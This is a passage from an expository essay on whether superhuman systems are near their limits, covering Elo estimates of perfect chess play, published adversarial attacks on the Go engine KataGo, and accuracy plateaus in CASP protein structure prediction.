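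The first step is only a definition, and its 25% target is modest, since an engine could reach it without winning a game by drawing half of them. The argument depends on the second step, which Regan calls plausible rather than proved. He requires some randomness because an opponent who could predict an engine's moves exactly could steer it into a position that it misplays.

Some evidence supports this second step. Stockfish 14 scored about 40% against Stockfish 17 in the slower games from balanced openings. Regan's earlier post *truth from zero* (2017) discusses AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish, in which Stockfish drew almost three-quarters of the games. Those draws alone gave it more than a third of the points against an opponent that had learned chess in a completely different way. But these results are against particular opponents, and Regan's premise covers every possible opponent,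 including those nobody has built.

The premise that a randomised Stockfish 17 is top-class is fairly simple to test. It would be false if any opponent reliably scored more than 75% against the engine from the normal starting position, at Regan's time limits. The rating gains of later Stockfish versions don't test this, because they probably come from games with openings that favour White.

The third step assumes that a single rating predicts a player's results against every opponent. If a player scored 75% against Stockfish but did better against weaker engines than the formula predicts, a rating based on the weaker engines could exceed the limit. Regan's argument itself limits only the score against Stockfish, which the formula then converts into a rating.

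Regan's estimate has also changed. In 2017 he put perfect play no higher than 3,500 or 3,600, assuming that slightly randomised versions of the champion programs could score at least 10–15% against any strategy. Stockfish 17's listed rating is already above that. Rating lists have different anchors, so this doesn't refute the 2017 assumption, but it is a reason to trust the predicted score more than the rating derived from it.

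### Extending the trends

Other estimates extrapolate a trend to perfect play. In *Perfect play*, a post on a computer-chess forum, elpapa suggested plotting engines' draw rate against their rating. Stronger engines draw more often with their equals, so the point at which the curve reaches 100% might be the rating of perfect play.

The highest guess in that discussion came from Tsvetkov, who bet in *Perfect play* on a figure well above 6,000. Two calculations gave much lower figures. A member called megamau took results from CCRL, an engine rating list, and measured how often each engine drew against opponents rated within 20 points of it. A straight line fitted to the draw rates reached 100% at a rating of 4,400. Another member, Kai Laskos, added up the shrinking gains from more thinking time and got about 4,450. He thought the true figure lay between 3,800 and 5,000.

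The estimates of 4,400 and 4,450 are less reliable than their agreement suggests. A draw rate can't pass 100%, so the real curve probably bends before it gets there, and a straight line doesn't show where. Laskos himself suspected that many of the strongest engines in the data were related, which would inflate their draw rates. In elpapa's thread, H. G. Muller made the more basic objection that two players can draw every game without playing perfectly, as long as neither makes a mistake big enough to lose.

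The sum of shrinking gains depends heavily on how fast they shrink. Suppose the next doubling of thinking time is worth 50 points and each later doubling is worth 90% of the one before. All future doublings then add 50/(1 − 0.9), or 500 points. If each is worth 95% of the one before, they add 1,000. It would be hard to tell 90% from 95% with a few noisy measurements, but the difference moves the ceiling by 500 points. And if the nth doubling is worth 50/n points, so that the gains are 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on, the sum grows without limit.

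The choice of openings affects both methods, because the same engines seem closer to the end of the curve when they start from balanced openings than when they start from openings that favour White.

Regan has also extrapolated trends from human players' moves. His measures include how often a player chooses the engine's preferred move and how much value the player's moves lose on average, by the engine's evaluation. According to the University at Buffalo notes, a line fitted to the rate of agreement reaches 100% at a rating above 5,000, while a line fitted to the average loss reaches zero at only 3,193.

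Neither endpoint represents perfect play. Regan notes that, at the search depths he uses, leading engines choose the same move in only about three positions out of four, so a perfect player wouldn't always match one of them. At 75% agreement, the first line gives a rating within Regan's range of 3,500 to 4,000. In the second measure, the engine that judged the moves ran in a quick mode that plays at about 3,100 to 3,200. A player with zero measured error would just be agreeing with that engine, and 3,193 is about the engine's own strength. Regan concludes that his data can't resolve differences above about 3,100, which makes 3,193 a measurement limit.

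Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, writes in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that 4,000 "could actually be the maximum possible rating achievable in chess". He thinks chess is a draw and that a player who calculates deeply enough can always steer the game to one. He estimates that this happens at about 4,000, after which players of similar strength can't beat each other. If chess is a draw, this is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it would support a ceiling of 3,800 or 4,500 equally well.

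### What the estimates imply for Stockfish

The different estimates are easier to judge as predictions about games. If Stockfish 17 is rated 3640 and never beats a player at the ceiling, the Elo formula gives these results:

| Highest possible rating | Stockfish 17's expected score | Games it would draw |
|---|---|---|
| 3,831 | 25% | 1 in 2 |
| 4,000 | 11% | about 2 in 9 |
| 4,400 | 1.2% | 1 in 40 |
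| 5,000 | 0.04% | about 1 in 1,250 |

These comparisons are rough, since the forum estimates and the figure of 3640 may not be on the same scale. Still, a ceiling of 4,400 would mean that the strongest possible player beats Stockfish in 39 games out of 40. Either Stockfish would have to make a losing mistake in nearly every game, or this player would have to be extraordinarily good at provoking one. Wins are so scarce in correspondence chess that a ceiling this high is hard to accept without strong evidence that engines share blind spots.

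A near-perfect engine may have almost the same rating as a perfect one. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical match in which one engine wins 12 games, loses none and draws 123,765. The winner could be playing perfectly and the loser almost perfectly, but their Elo ratings would differ by only 0.03 points.

### Perfect play and exploiting an opponent

All of this assumes that a perfect player would have the highest rating, but its rating might be quite ordinary. In the discussion that Tsvetkov joined, Uri Blass objected that a player that only avoids changing the theoretical result might usually draw with Stockfish, because it wouldn't look for moves that cause Stockfish to blunder.

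A player that chose at random among drawing moves might open with a pointless pawn move, drift into a slightly worse position and then find the only moves that hold it. If it drew every game, its rating would settle near the average of its opponents. It would be rated about 3,600 among engines at that level and about 3,000 among engines 600 points weaker. (It would win some games in practice, since weaker opponents sometimes lose without any help.)

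Laskos replied that the perfect player could use a complete table of chess positions that also records how far away a win is. Such a table would help the player finish won games efficiently, but it wouldn't help much with Blass's problem, because distances to a win don't distinguish one drawn position from another.

Experiments with Nine Men's Morris, a board game that is also a draw with perfect play, show how much this matters. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) compares two kinds of program that both play perfectly. One treats all draws as equal. The other ranks drawn positions by where best play leads, and chooses those in which the balance of pieces usually favours it. For example, it steers towards endings where it has six stones against three. The opponent can hold the draw in theory, but often loses before reaching such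 an ending.

Two kinds of perfect program, one that treated all draws alike and one that ranked them, each played at least 200 games against the same imperfect opponent. At the opponent's weakest setting, the first won 17% of its games and the second won 57%. The remaining games were draws, because perfect players don't lose from a drawn start. Counting a draw as half a win, the programs scored 58.5% and 78.5%, which correspond to leads of about 60 and 225 Elo over the opponent. Their ratings therefore differed by about 165 points, even though both played perfectly.

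The gap narrowed when the opponent searched about eight times as many positions, with the two programs winning 12% and 25% of their games. Against players with the master title on a gaming website, the program that treated all draws alike won 11 of 47 games, and the one that ranked them won 18 of 36.

A weak solution of a game avoids losing but may miss a win against a fallible opponent. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a stronger kind of solution, which finds the best reply to every mistake an opponent makes, and provides one for 6×6 Othello. A program using it would take every win its opponent allowed, but unlike Gévay and Danner's program, it wouldn't choose moves to make mistakes more likely.

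A player that knew Stockfish would misplay a certain position might make a theoretically losing move to reach it. This could earn more points against Stockfish than any perfect strategy, but it might fail badly against another opponent. The best possible score against one engine is therefore a different ceiling from the best possible score against a pool of players, and perfect play may not reach either.

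Poker programs show how far apart these measures can be. Bowling and colleagues tested older programs against the nearly perfect Cepheus and also calculated how much each would lose to an opponent designed to exploit it as fully as possible. The losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
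| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 9 | 37 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against Cepheus and would have looked close to perfect in such a match. But an exploiter could win nearly twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris, almost nine times the roughly 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker opponent.

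The leading programs in the annual computer poker competition also beat each other by tiny margins, even though some were far more exploitable than others. Close results between strong players therefore don't show that no opponent could do much better against them. Unlike poker, chess has no hidden cards, and a single perfect strategy can guarantee at least the theoretical result without bluffing. But the poker results still make frequent draws between chess engines weaker evidence for Regan's premise, because his premise includes opponents that know the engine's weaknesses.

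Testing the premise properly would take a determined search for such opponents. In Go, researchers have trained programs specifically to find the weaknesses of superhuman players, and those programs have beaten them.

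## Go: rating gains, exploitable weaknesses and human improvement

Go players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by filling every empty point next to those stones. White moves second and usually receives 6½ or 7½ points in compensation. The half point prevents tied scores, so almost every game has a winner.

Go ratings are much less compressed than chess ratings. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, beat its predecessor AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 363 points. In chess, AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero led Stockfish by only 100 points, because most of their games were draws.

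Go is also far from solved. The full board allows about 10¹⁷² positions, compared with 5 × 10²⁰ in checkers, which has been solved. Nobody has a perfect Go player to test engines against, whereas Jones had one for small Hex boards.

### From AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) put the version of AlphaGo that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at about 3,700 Elo, AlphaGo Master at about 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000 after 40 days of training. *truth from zero* gives AlphaGo Zero's exact rating as 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human.

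The program passed the 2016 version within three days and reached Master's level after 21. Its rating rose by roughly 400 points with each doubling of the training time, both between days 3 and 21 and over the last 19 days. Measured per day, the same gains look like the start of a plateau, because the program gained about 1,100 points in the first period and fewer than 400 in the second.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, also learns mainly from self-play. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, its creator David Wu (lightvector) advises anyone extrapolating its ratings to plot them against the logarithm of the training data. He says that in many games Elo grows roughly logarithmically with data.

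According to the KataGo project, a five-month run that ended in June 2020 finished more than 700 Elo above the 19-day run of June 2019. Better training methods let the later run overtake the earlier one in 12 to 14 days. The current run started in November 2020 on volunteers' computers. In July 2026 KataGo's training page listed 95.3 million games in this run, and by November the total had risen about 12%, to 106.3 million. At November's pace, doubling the total again would take about five years, so more of the same training can only add strength slowly.

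New designs have brought faster gains. In March 2026 a contributor released a strong network trained mostly on KataGo's existing games, using a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters). In July KataGo added support for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and its developers described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. By November a transformer was the top-rated network. The developers suspected that training problems were still limiting the transformers.

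KataGo's gains have slowed when it repeats the same training, but not when its developers change the method. The size of the recent gains is harder to measure because KataGo's ratings come entirely from games between its own networks. The developers pair a variety of networks to reduce rock-paper-scissors effects, but warn that the ratings may still be "mildly inflated".

The ratings also compare networks that search the same number of positions, which favours large, slow ones. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 Elo. A network that runs at a third of another's speed would therefore need a listed rating about 240 to 400 points higher to match it in equal time.

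An early network in the current run was rated about 13,227, a figure that high only because the scale sets random play at zero. Wu trusts little except the rating differences between neighbouring networks. He reads a lead of 1,150 points as six steps, in each of which one player beats the next by three games to one. Such a lead implies odds of 750 to 1 between the first and last players, but nobody has measured those odds directly.

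### Handicap stones and small boards

Handicap games also measure the gap between players. The weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first, won the second by 4½ points and won the third by 11½.

The stones gave Shin an initial lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, put his lead at the start of the final game at 18½ points and his chance of winning at 99%. Engines normally calculate such percentages by assuming engine-quality play on both sides. Shin had lost the first game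 with the same advantage.

Three games are too few to establish the right handicap. A player with a 20% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about one time in ten, and a player with a 90% chance would lose at least one about one time in four. The two-stone result, measured under these time limits, therefore has a wide margin of error.

The result also shows that a large Elo lead can correspond to a small advantage on the board. If KataGo led Shin by 1,500 Elo in even games, as AlphaGo Zero led the best human of 2017, Shin would win about one game in 5,600. Yet a head start of about 17 points on the board may be enough to make their games close. Elo measures how reliably the stronger player wins, not the winning margin. At this level a few points decide most games, so an engine could gain hundreds of Elo by finding only a few more points per game.

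Any estimate of how far KataGo is from perfect play is a guess. Before strong Go programs existed, players said that a top professional would need three stones against God. If that were true, and two stones were the right handicap against KataGo, KataGo would be about one stone short of perfection. But this estimate rests on a saying and three games. A perfect player that also set traps might be able to give a human more than three stones.

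Researchers have exact answers only for small boards. Erik van der Werf's program solved the 5×5 board in 2002, showing that Black can start in the centre and win every point. For the 9×9 board, KataGo's developers publish large books of evaluated openings, which rest on engine analysis rather than proof. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines the engine had judged to be draws remained draws in the 2026 edition, while some other evaluations changed considerably. The stability of the draws suggests that the main lines are close to correct, though both editions could share the same error.

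Exact measurement is also possible in parts of the full game. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles that split into separate areas, for which a solver can calculate the best moves and exact scores. Researchers can use these puzzles to measure how more training and more search affect an engine's distance from perfect play. The method covers only the endgame, and KataGo's worst known mistakes happen earlier.

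### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Handicaps depend on the opponent as well as the engine. Shin needed two stones against KataGo, but a Go expert who knew one of its weaknesses gave a top-ranked KataGo bot nine stones and still won. The expert learned the technique from a program built for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

Wang and colleagues trained attacking programs on games against fixed copies of KataGo. Each attacker began with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network, which it could query on any position but whose parameters it could not see. The team started with an early, weaker version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the attacker improved, then let KataGo search more deeply.

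The first attacker trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The team then barred KataGo from passing until it was safe to do so, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training against the repaired version produced a much more serious attack. The new program gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. An amateur can easily learn to see the threat. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

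Training this attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which is enough for KataGo to play far above the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The expert on Wang's team used the same trick without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against the KataGo bot. Other people have used it against several other top engines.

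KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later KataGo versions and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Go program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
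|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after retraining | Revised ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after retraining | Revised ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Revised ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
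| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Revised ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Revised ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life.

Over the nine rounds of defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker then found a slightly different ring. People find these variants about equally difficult, but what KataGo learned from one did not reliably carry over to another.

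The defence still made attacks harder. One fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The final attacker took 26% as much computing power to train as the defended program, and won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues think retraining might eventually close the gap if the attacks are varied enough, but they found that creating new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

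Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, meaning that they combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that they judged a group's safety by a local method that failed on large rings. The team trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but it also lost to ring attacks. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes this program as just below superhuman strength, so it is a slightly weaker test than KataGo itself.

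Self-play is the remaining possible cause. If both copies of a program misjudge a ring in the same way, neither is likely to build or attack one, so the training games never expose the error. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* nonetheless reports progress from changing the network. Its design, which combines transformer and conventional layers, raised win rates in 19×19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9% and dealt better with circular patterns. Showing that such a network is safe would require training a new attacker against it, since KataGo's retrained versions also did well against the old attackers.

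Regan's argument about chess assumes that a top engine could take at least a quarter of the points from any opponent. In Go, the 2022 version of KataGo took 3% of the points from Wang's attacker when searching 4,096 positions a move and 28% when searching ten million. Chess engines may be harder to exploit because they rely more on deep search, but years of strong results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness in Go.

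### How a rating can miss a serious error

An attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo would be rated about 600 points above KataGo if only those games counted. But the attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo easily beats, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's rating list does not include the attacker.

Including such an attacker among a KataGo network's opponents would barely change the network's rating. If the network scores 50% against its usual opponents, and one game in every thousand is against an equally rated attacker that wins 97% of the time, its average score falls to about 49.95%, which lowers its rating by a third of an Elo point. The early network rated at 13,227 had a margin of error of about 12 points after more than 3,000 games, so the gain from removing the weakness completely would be too small to detect.

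During the last three-quarters of its training, KataGo became much stronger in normal games but continued to misjudge rings of stones. Wang and colleagues found that the attack that beat the strongest 2022 network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training.

If KataGo's rating stopped rising, that could mean only that the engine had run out of mistakes that other KataGo networks punish, not that it had run out of mistakes altogether. The attacks are also limited evidence of room for improvement, because removing the ring weakness would make KataGo much safer against people who know the trick but not noticeably better against anyone else.

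### Professional play before and after AlphaGo

Human Go play also plateaued. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If those chances were 47% and 52%, for example, the human move was five percentage points worse. The calculations covered 58 billion alternative game patterns, or about 10,000 for every human move.

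By this measure, the quality of professional play changed little in the decades before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose significantly. Professionals also began to play more moves that had not appeared in earlier games. These new moves became associated with better decisions, so the researchers suggested that AI had encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore.

Memorised engine moves could produce the same pattern. A professional who copies an engine's unfamiliar opening plays a move that is absent from earlier game records and good by an engine's standards. Once others copy it, the move is no longer new, but it still raises their quality scores. The link between novelty and quality is therefore not enough to tell whether players have learned to think differently or have memorised better lines.

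Memory should help most in the opening and in standard corner sequences, and much less in the middle of a game, where positions rarely repeat. Better play in unfamiliar middlegame positions would therefore be stronger evidence of improved judgment. Shin drew on both memory and judgment in his second game against KataGo. He protected his lead by opening with a long corner sequence that left less space for complications. KataGo then attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin had to find the right answer himself. He thought for a while that he was losing.

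The scoring method may exaggerate the improvement a little. Professionals now study with programs similar to the one that scored their moves, so they may have picked up its stylistic preferences as well as its knowledge. Mistakes that the program also misses would not lower their scores. But engines are so much stronger than people in ordinary positions that closer agreement with them must mostly reflect better play.

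Professional Go players improved within a few years of 2015, too quickly for any change in human intelligence to explain. Their earlier plateau had come from what they knew and how they learned, whether they then improved mainly through new ideas or by memorising better lines. In 2015, though, someone looking at the professional record could have concluded that human Go was near its ceiling. The players had trained since childhood, competed for large prizes and studied one another's games for decades without much improvement. The saying about three stones against God would have supported that conclusion.

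Self-play may limit an engine in a similar way, since a program that learns from its own games has no outside opponent to expose what it overlooks. KataGo learned about rings only after people and attacking programs had used them against it. Unlike the professionals, however, the best Go engines don't have a much stronger player to learn from.

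## Protein structure prediction: where accuracy has levelled off and why

Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, which gives prediction programs an external standard that Go lacks. The best programs now match these measurements so closely that measurement errors may be limiting their scores.

### The task and the CASP trials

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can determine the shape from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays, from electron microscope images of frozen molecules (cryo-EM), or from the magnetic signals of its atoms (NMR). This can take months or years, while reading the amino acid sequence is quick and cheap.

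CASP has tested prediction programs since 1994. The programs predict structures that are not yet public, so they can't do well by memorising the answers, and independent assessors score the predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in 2024.

These programs are superhuman in a different sense from chess engines. Nobody can work out a protein's detailed shape from its sequence unaided, so the relevant human competitor is an expert using software. For much of CASP's history, such experts did better than fully automatic servers, but in 2024 the highest-scoring entry for single proteins was a server. GDT_TS does not measure a lead over people, because it compares predictions only with laboratory structures.

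In CASP's early rounds, the assessors mainly asked whether the programs were useful at all. Progress was slow until 2018, when DeepMind entered the first version of AlphaFold. In 2020, AlphaFold2 raised the median of the best scores above 90.

AlphaFold2 first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. Two positions that tend to change together across these relatives probably touch in the folded protein, since a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other. A neural network trained on known structures uses these clues to predict atomic coordinates and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

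The best scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although AlphaFold3 came out during that round. Most of the remaining progress came from proteins that earlier programs had predicted badly. ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold2, had the same median score as AlphaFold3 in 2024 but a lower average. It scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold3 on seven targets, three of which were viral proteins.

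### Is experimental uncertainty the limit?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, think that predictions for most single proteins match experimental structures about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also see barely any room for improvement in backbone predictions. Scores are distributed as we would expect if errors in the reference structures capped the scores, with good predictions bunching near the cap while bad ones catch up.

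Predictions have also exposed errors in the experimental structures used as references. In 2024 an assessor compared predicted and experimental structures with the underlying cryo-EM data and suggested improvements to the experimental structures of three targets.

But a weakness shared by the leading programs could produce the same distribution. Most of the successful entries in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, so their levelling off at the same score is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it would be if the methods were independent. Draws between related chess engines are weak evidence of perfect play for the same reason.

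A direct test of the organisers' explanation would have two laboratories independently determine the structure of the same protein, then score one result against the other. If the two results agreed no better than the best predictions agreed with either, the explanation would be hard to dispute. For single proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue from the distribution of scores instead.

In 2024, CASP tested predictions on a related problem, the arrangement of water and ions around an RNA molecule. Two independent cryo-EM studies of the same molecule gave an estimate of the highest achievable agreement, and the predictions fell well short of it.

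Even the agreement between two matching experiments would understate the ceiling on prediction accuracy. If each laboratory structure has random errors of the same typical size, the two differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from the true structure. A perfect prediction would therefore agree with each experiment better than the experiments agree with each other.

GDT_TS averages the percentages of alpha carbons predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their reference positions, so it ignores errors below 1 ångström. If experimental uncertainty limited a perfect prediction to a score of 92, and every alpha carbon in the reference lay within 2 ångströms of its true position, then 32% of them would have to be more than 1 ångström off, since (68 + 100 + 100 + 100)/4 = 92.

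The missing points seem too many to come from imprecise measurement alone. Some probably come from parts of the protein that move, or that settled into a particular position when the laboratory froze or crystallised it. The reference then records only one of several correct shapes, and a program loses points for predicting another. This is still a measurement limit, but more precise instruments wouldn't remove it.

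Large proteins fit the organisers' explanation less well. In 2024, CASP scored 54 proteins or parts of proteins in the single-protein category, and the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of them. Of those 21, 18 came from targets with 500 or more amino acids. Large proteins have more parts that can shift relative to each other, which lowers a score based on a single overall fit, but the programs may also be worse at predicting them.

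In other cases the program may lack information it needs. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the groups collectively found the overall fold of every target, but lists shape changes caused by neighbouring chains among the remaining difficulties. If a protein takes on its measured shape only when it binds a partner, a program given only one of the two sequences may have no way to predict that shape. That would be a task limit, and supplying the partner's sequence would remove it.

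Experimental uncertainty is a good explanation for why accuracy has levelled off on the typical protein, where the best predictions have scored above 90 since 2020. It is a weaker explanation for the two-fifths of targets that still score below 90.

### Complexes, antibodies and RNA

Many proteins work only when joined to others. For these complexes, CASP scores how well a program predicts which amino acids touch across the boundary between two chains:

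ICS = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of predicted contacts that are real, and R is the share of real contacts that the program predicted. If the experiment shows 50 contacts and the program predicts 60, of which 44 are right, P is 73%, R is 88% and the score is 0.8.

The median of the best scores in 2024 was also about 0.8. It rose greatly in 2022, when groups applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes, and a little more in 2024, perhaps because the targets were easier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have no data on the limit that experimental error sets on the score, but think it is probably higher than 0.8.

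The complex an antibody forms with its target is much harder to predict. AlphaFold relies on positions in proteins that change together over evolution, but an antibody develops within one animal's immune system and has no long evolutionary history with the molecule it binds. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the complexes tested as highly challenging, especially those containing antibodies. Each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of the highly challenging complexes.

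One team did considerably better on antibodies by adding an older method. It used a physics-based program to try ways of fitting the antibody to the molecule it binds, then generated and refined many structures with AlphaFold. It still did poorly on three of the eight targets, and the organisers can't tell how much the physics contributed. Generating more predictions with AlphaFold alone helped less. For many targets, CASP gave every group about 8,000 AlphaFold structures, which helped some of the weaker groups but generally didn't improve agreement with experiment.

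RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, also folds into complicated shapes. CASP included 42 RNA targets in 2024, and deep learning did no better on them than traditional methods. Nearly all predictions were poor unless a laboratory had already determined a related structure that programs could use as a template. The programs usually got right the standard base pairs that form RNA's double-helical stretches, but missed the irregular pairs. In one target, the closest prediction contained none of the six irregular pairs that the experiment had found.

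Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. They also think RNA may be inherently harder to predict.

Comparing the categories helps to separate measurement limits from method limits:

| Category in 2024 | Best results | Evidence about the cause | Likely main limit |
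|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT_TS above 90 | Typical scores stand still while bad ones improve | Measurement, for most targets |
| Protein complexes | Median ICS about 0.8 | A new method brought a huge gain in 2022 | Method |
| Antibody complexes | Mostly wrong for most groups | A team that combined methods did better | Method |
| RNA without a template | Poor | Predictions are better when a template exists | Method, including training data |

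Researchers use the same laboratory techniques and the same score for RNA molecules with and without a known relative, but predictions score higher when a relative can serve as a template. This shows that the score can register a good RNA prediction, so the low scores must come mostly from what the programs can't yet do. The case is less complete for ordinary protein complexes, because nobody has measured how well two experiments would agree on the contacts.

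### New systems and the 2026 round

The 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau", according to CASP (2026). The organisers responded by concentrating the 2026 round on immune complexes, RNA and DNA, moving structures, small molecules bound to proteins, and difficult proteins, such as very large ones or those with few known relatives.

The 2026 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins, protein complexes overall and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their structures. Some group comes first in every round, so these rankings can't show whether accuracy rose. A fair comparison with 2024 would need to account for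 the harder targets in 2026, for example by running an unchanged program on both years' targets.

Another 2026 system, ESMFold2, did better on antibodies by a different route. Released in May by the research organisation Biohub, it uses a language model trained on protein sequences and can work without aligning the sequences of a protein's relatives. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that it passed a standard quality threshold for 50% of a set of antibody complexes, compared with 47% for AlphaFold3 using the relatives' sequences. Tamarind Bio, which sells access to ESMFold2, gives a figure of 55% for antibodies in *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*. For protein complexes in general, it reports a success rate of 71% from a single sequence and 77% with the relatives included. Both sources' figures leave about half of the antibody complexes unsolved.

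Biohub also reports that using more computing power for each prediction can greatly improve ESMFold2's results. If so, the earlier limit on accuracy for complexes came at least partly from the method or the computing power used.

General-purpose AI agents have begun to attempt protein structure prediction. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that leading coding agents predict structures reasonably well if they can consult databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy drops sharply, and they choose between their own attempts barely better than chance. Like AlphaFold2, these agents depend heavily on data biologists have already recorded.

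### What a high GDT_TS leaves out

GDT_TS compares one predicted shape with one measured shape, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. In 2024, CASP included ten targets with more than one distinct shape, some of them containing DNA or RNA. The assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one target had a previously unknown shape that any group predicted accurately, and even for that target, the structure of a distant relative was available.

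Other stretches of protein have no fixed shape. CASP asked groups to predict the range of positions taken up by a flexible link of six amino acids between two parts of a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 structures with an estimate of how common each one was. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory data on the link.

Even a correct structure may not answer a biologist's or drug designer's question. In another part of the 2024 round, groups ranked candidate drug molecules by how tightly they would bind to a protein. Their rankings reached a Kendall's τ of only 0.42, so they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings didn't improve when the organisers gave the groups the experimental structures and asked them to try again. Better structure prediction alone would not have helped with this task, so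 a plateau in structure prediction is weak evidence of how much drug design can still improve.

### Larger language models and the effects of mutations

A high GDT_TS also doesn't mean that a program can tell what happens when one amino acid replaces another. A mutation can ruin a protein while hardly moving its backbone. Researchers often predict such effects with protein language models, which learn by guessing hidden amino acids from the rest of a sequence. To judge a mutation, they compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the new and the original amino acid:

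score = ln(p_new / p_original)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation is harmful, because such a change would be rare among natural proteins.

ProteinGym, the standard test, compares these scores with laboratory measurements. It covers 217 experiments and millions of mutated sequences, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026). The result is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the measurements and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

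Making the models larger helps only up to a point. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list three families in which medium-sized models beat the largest:

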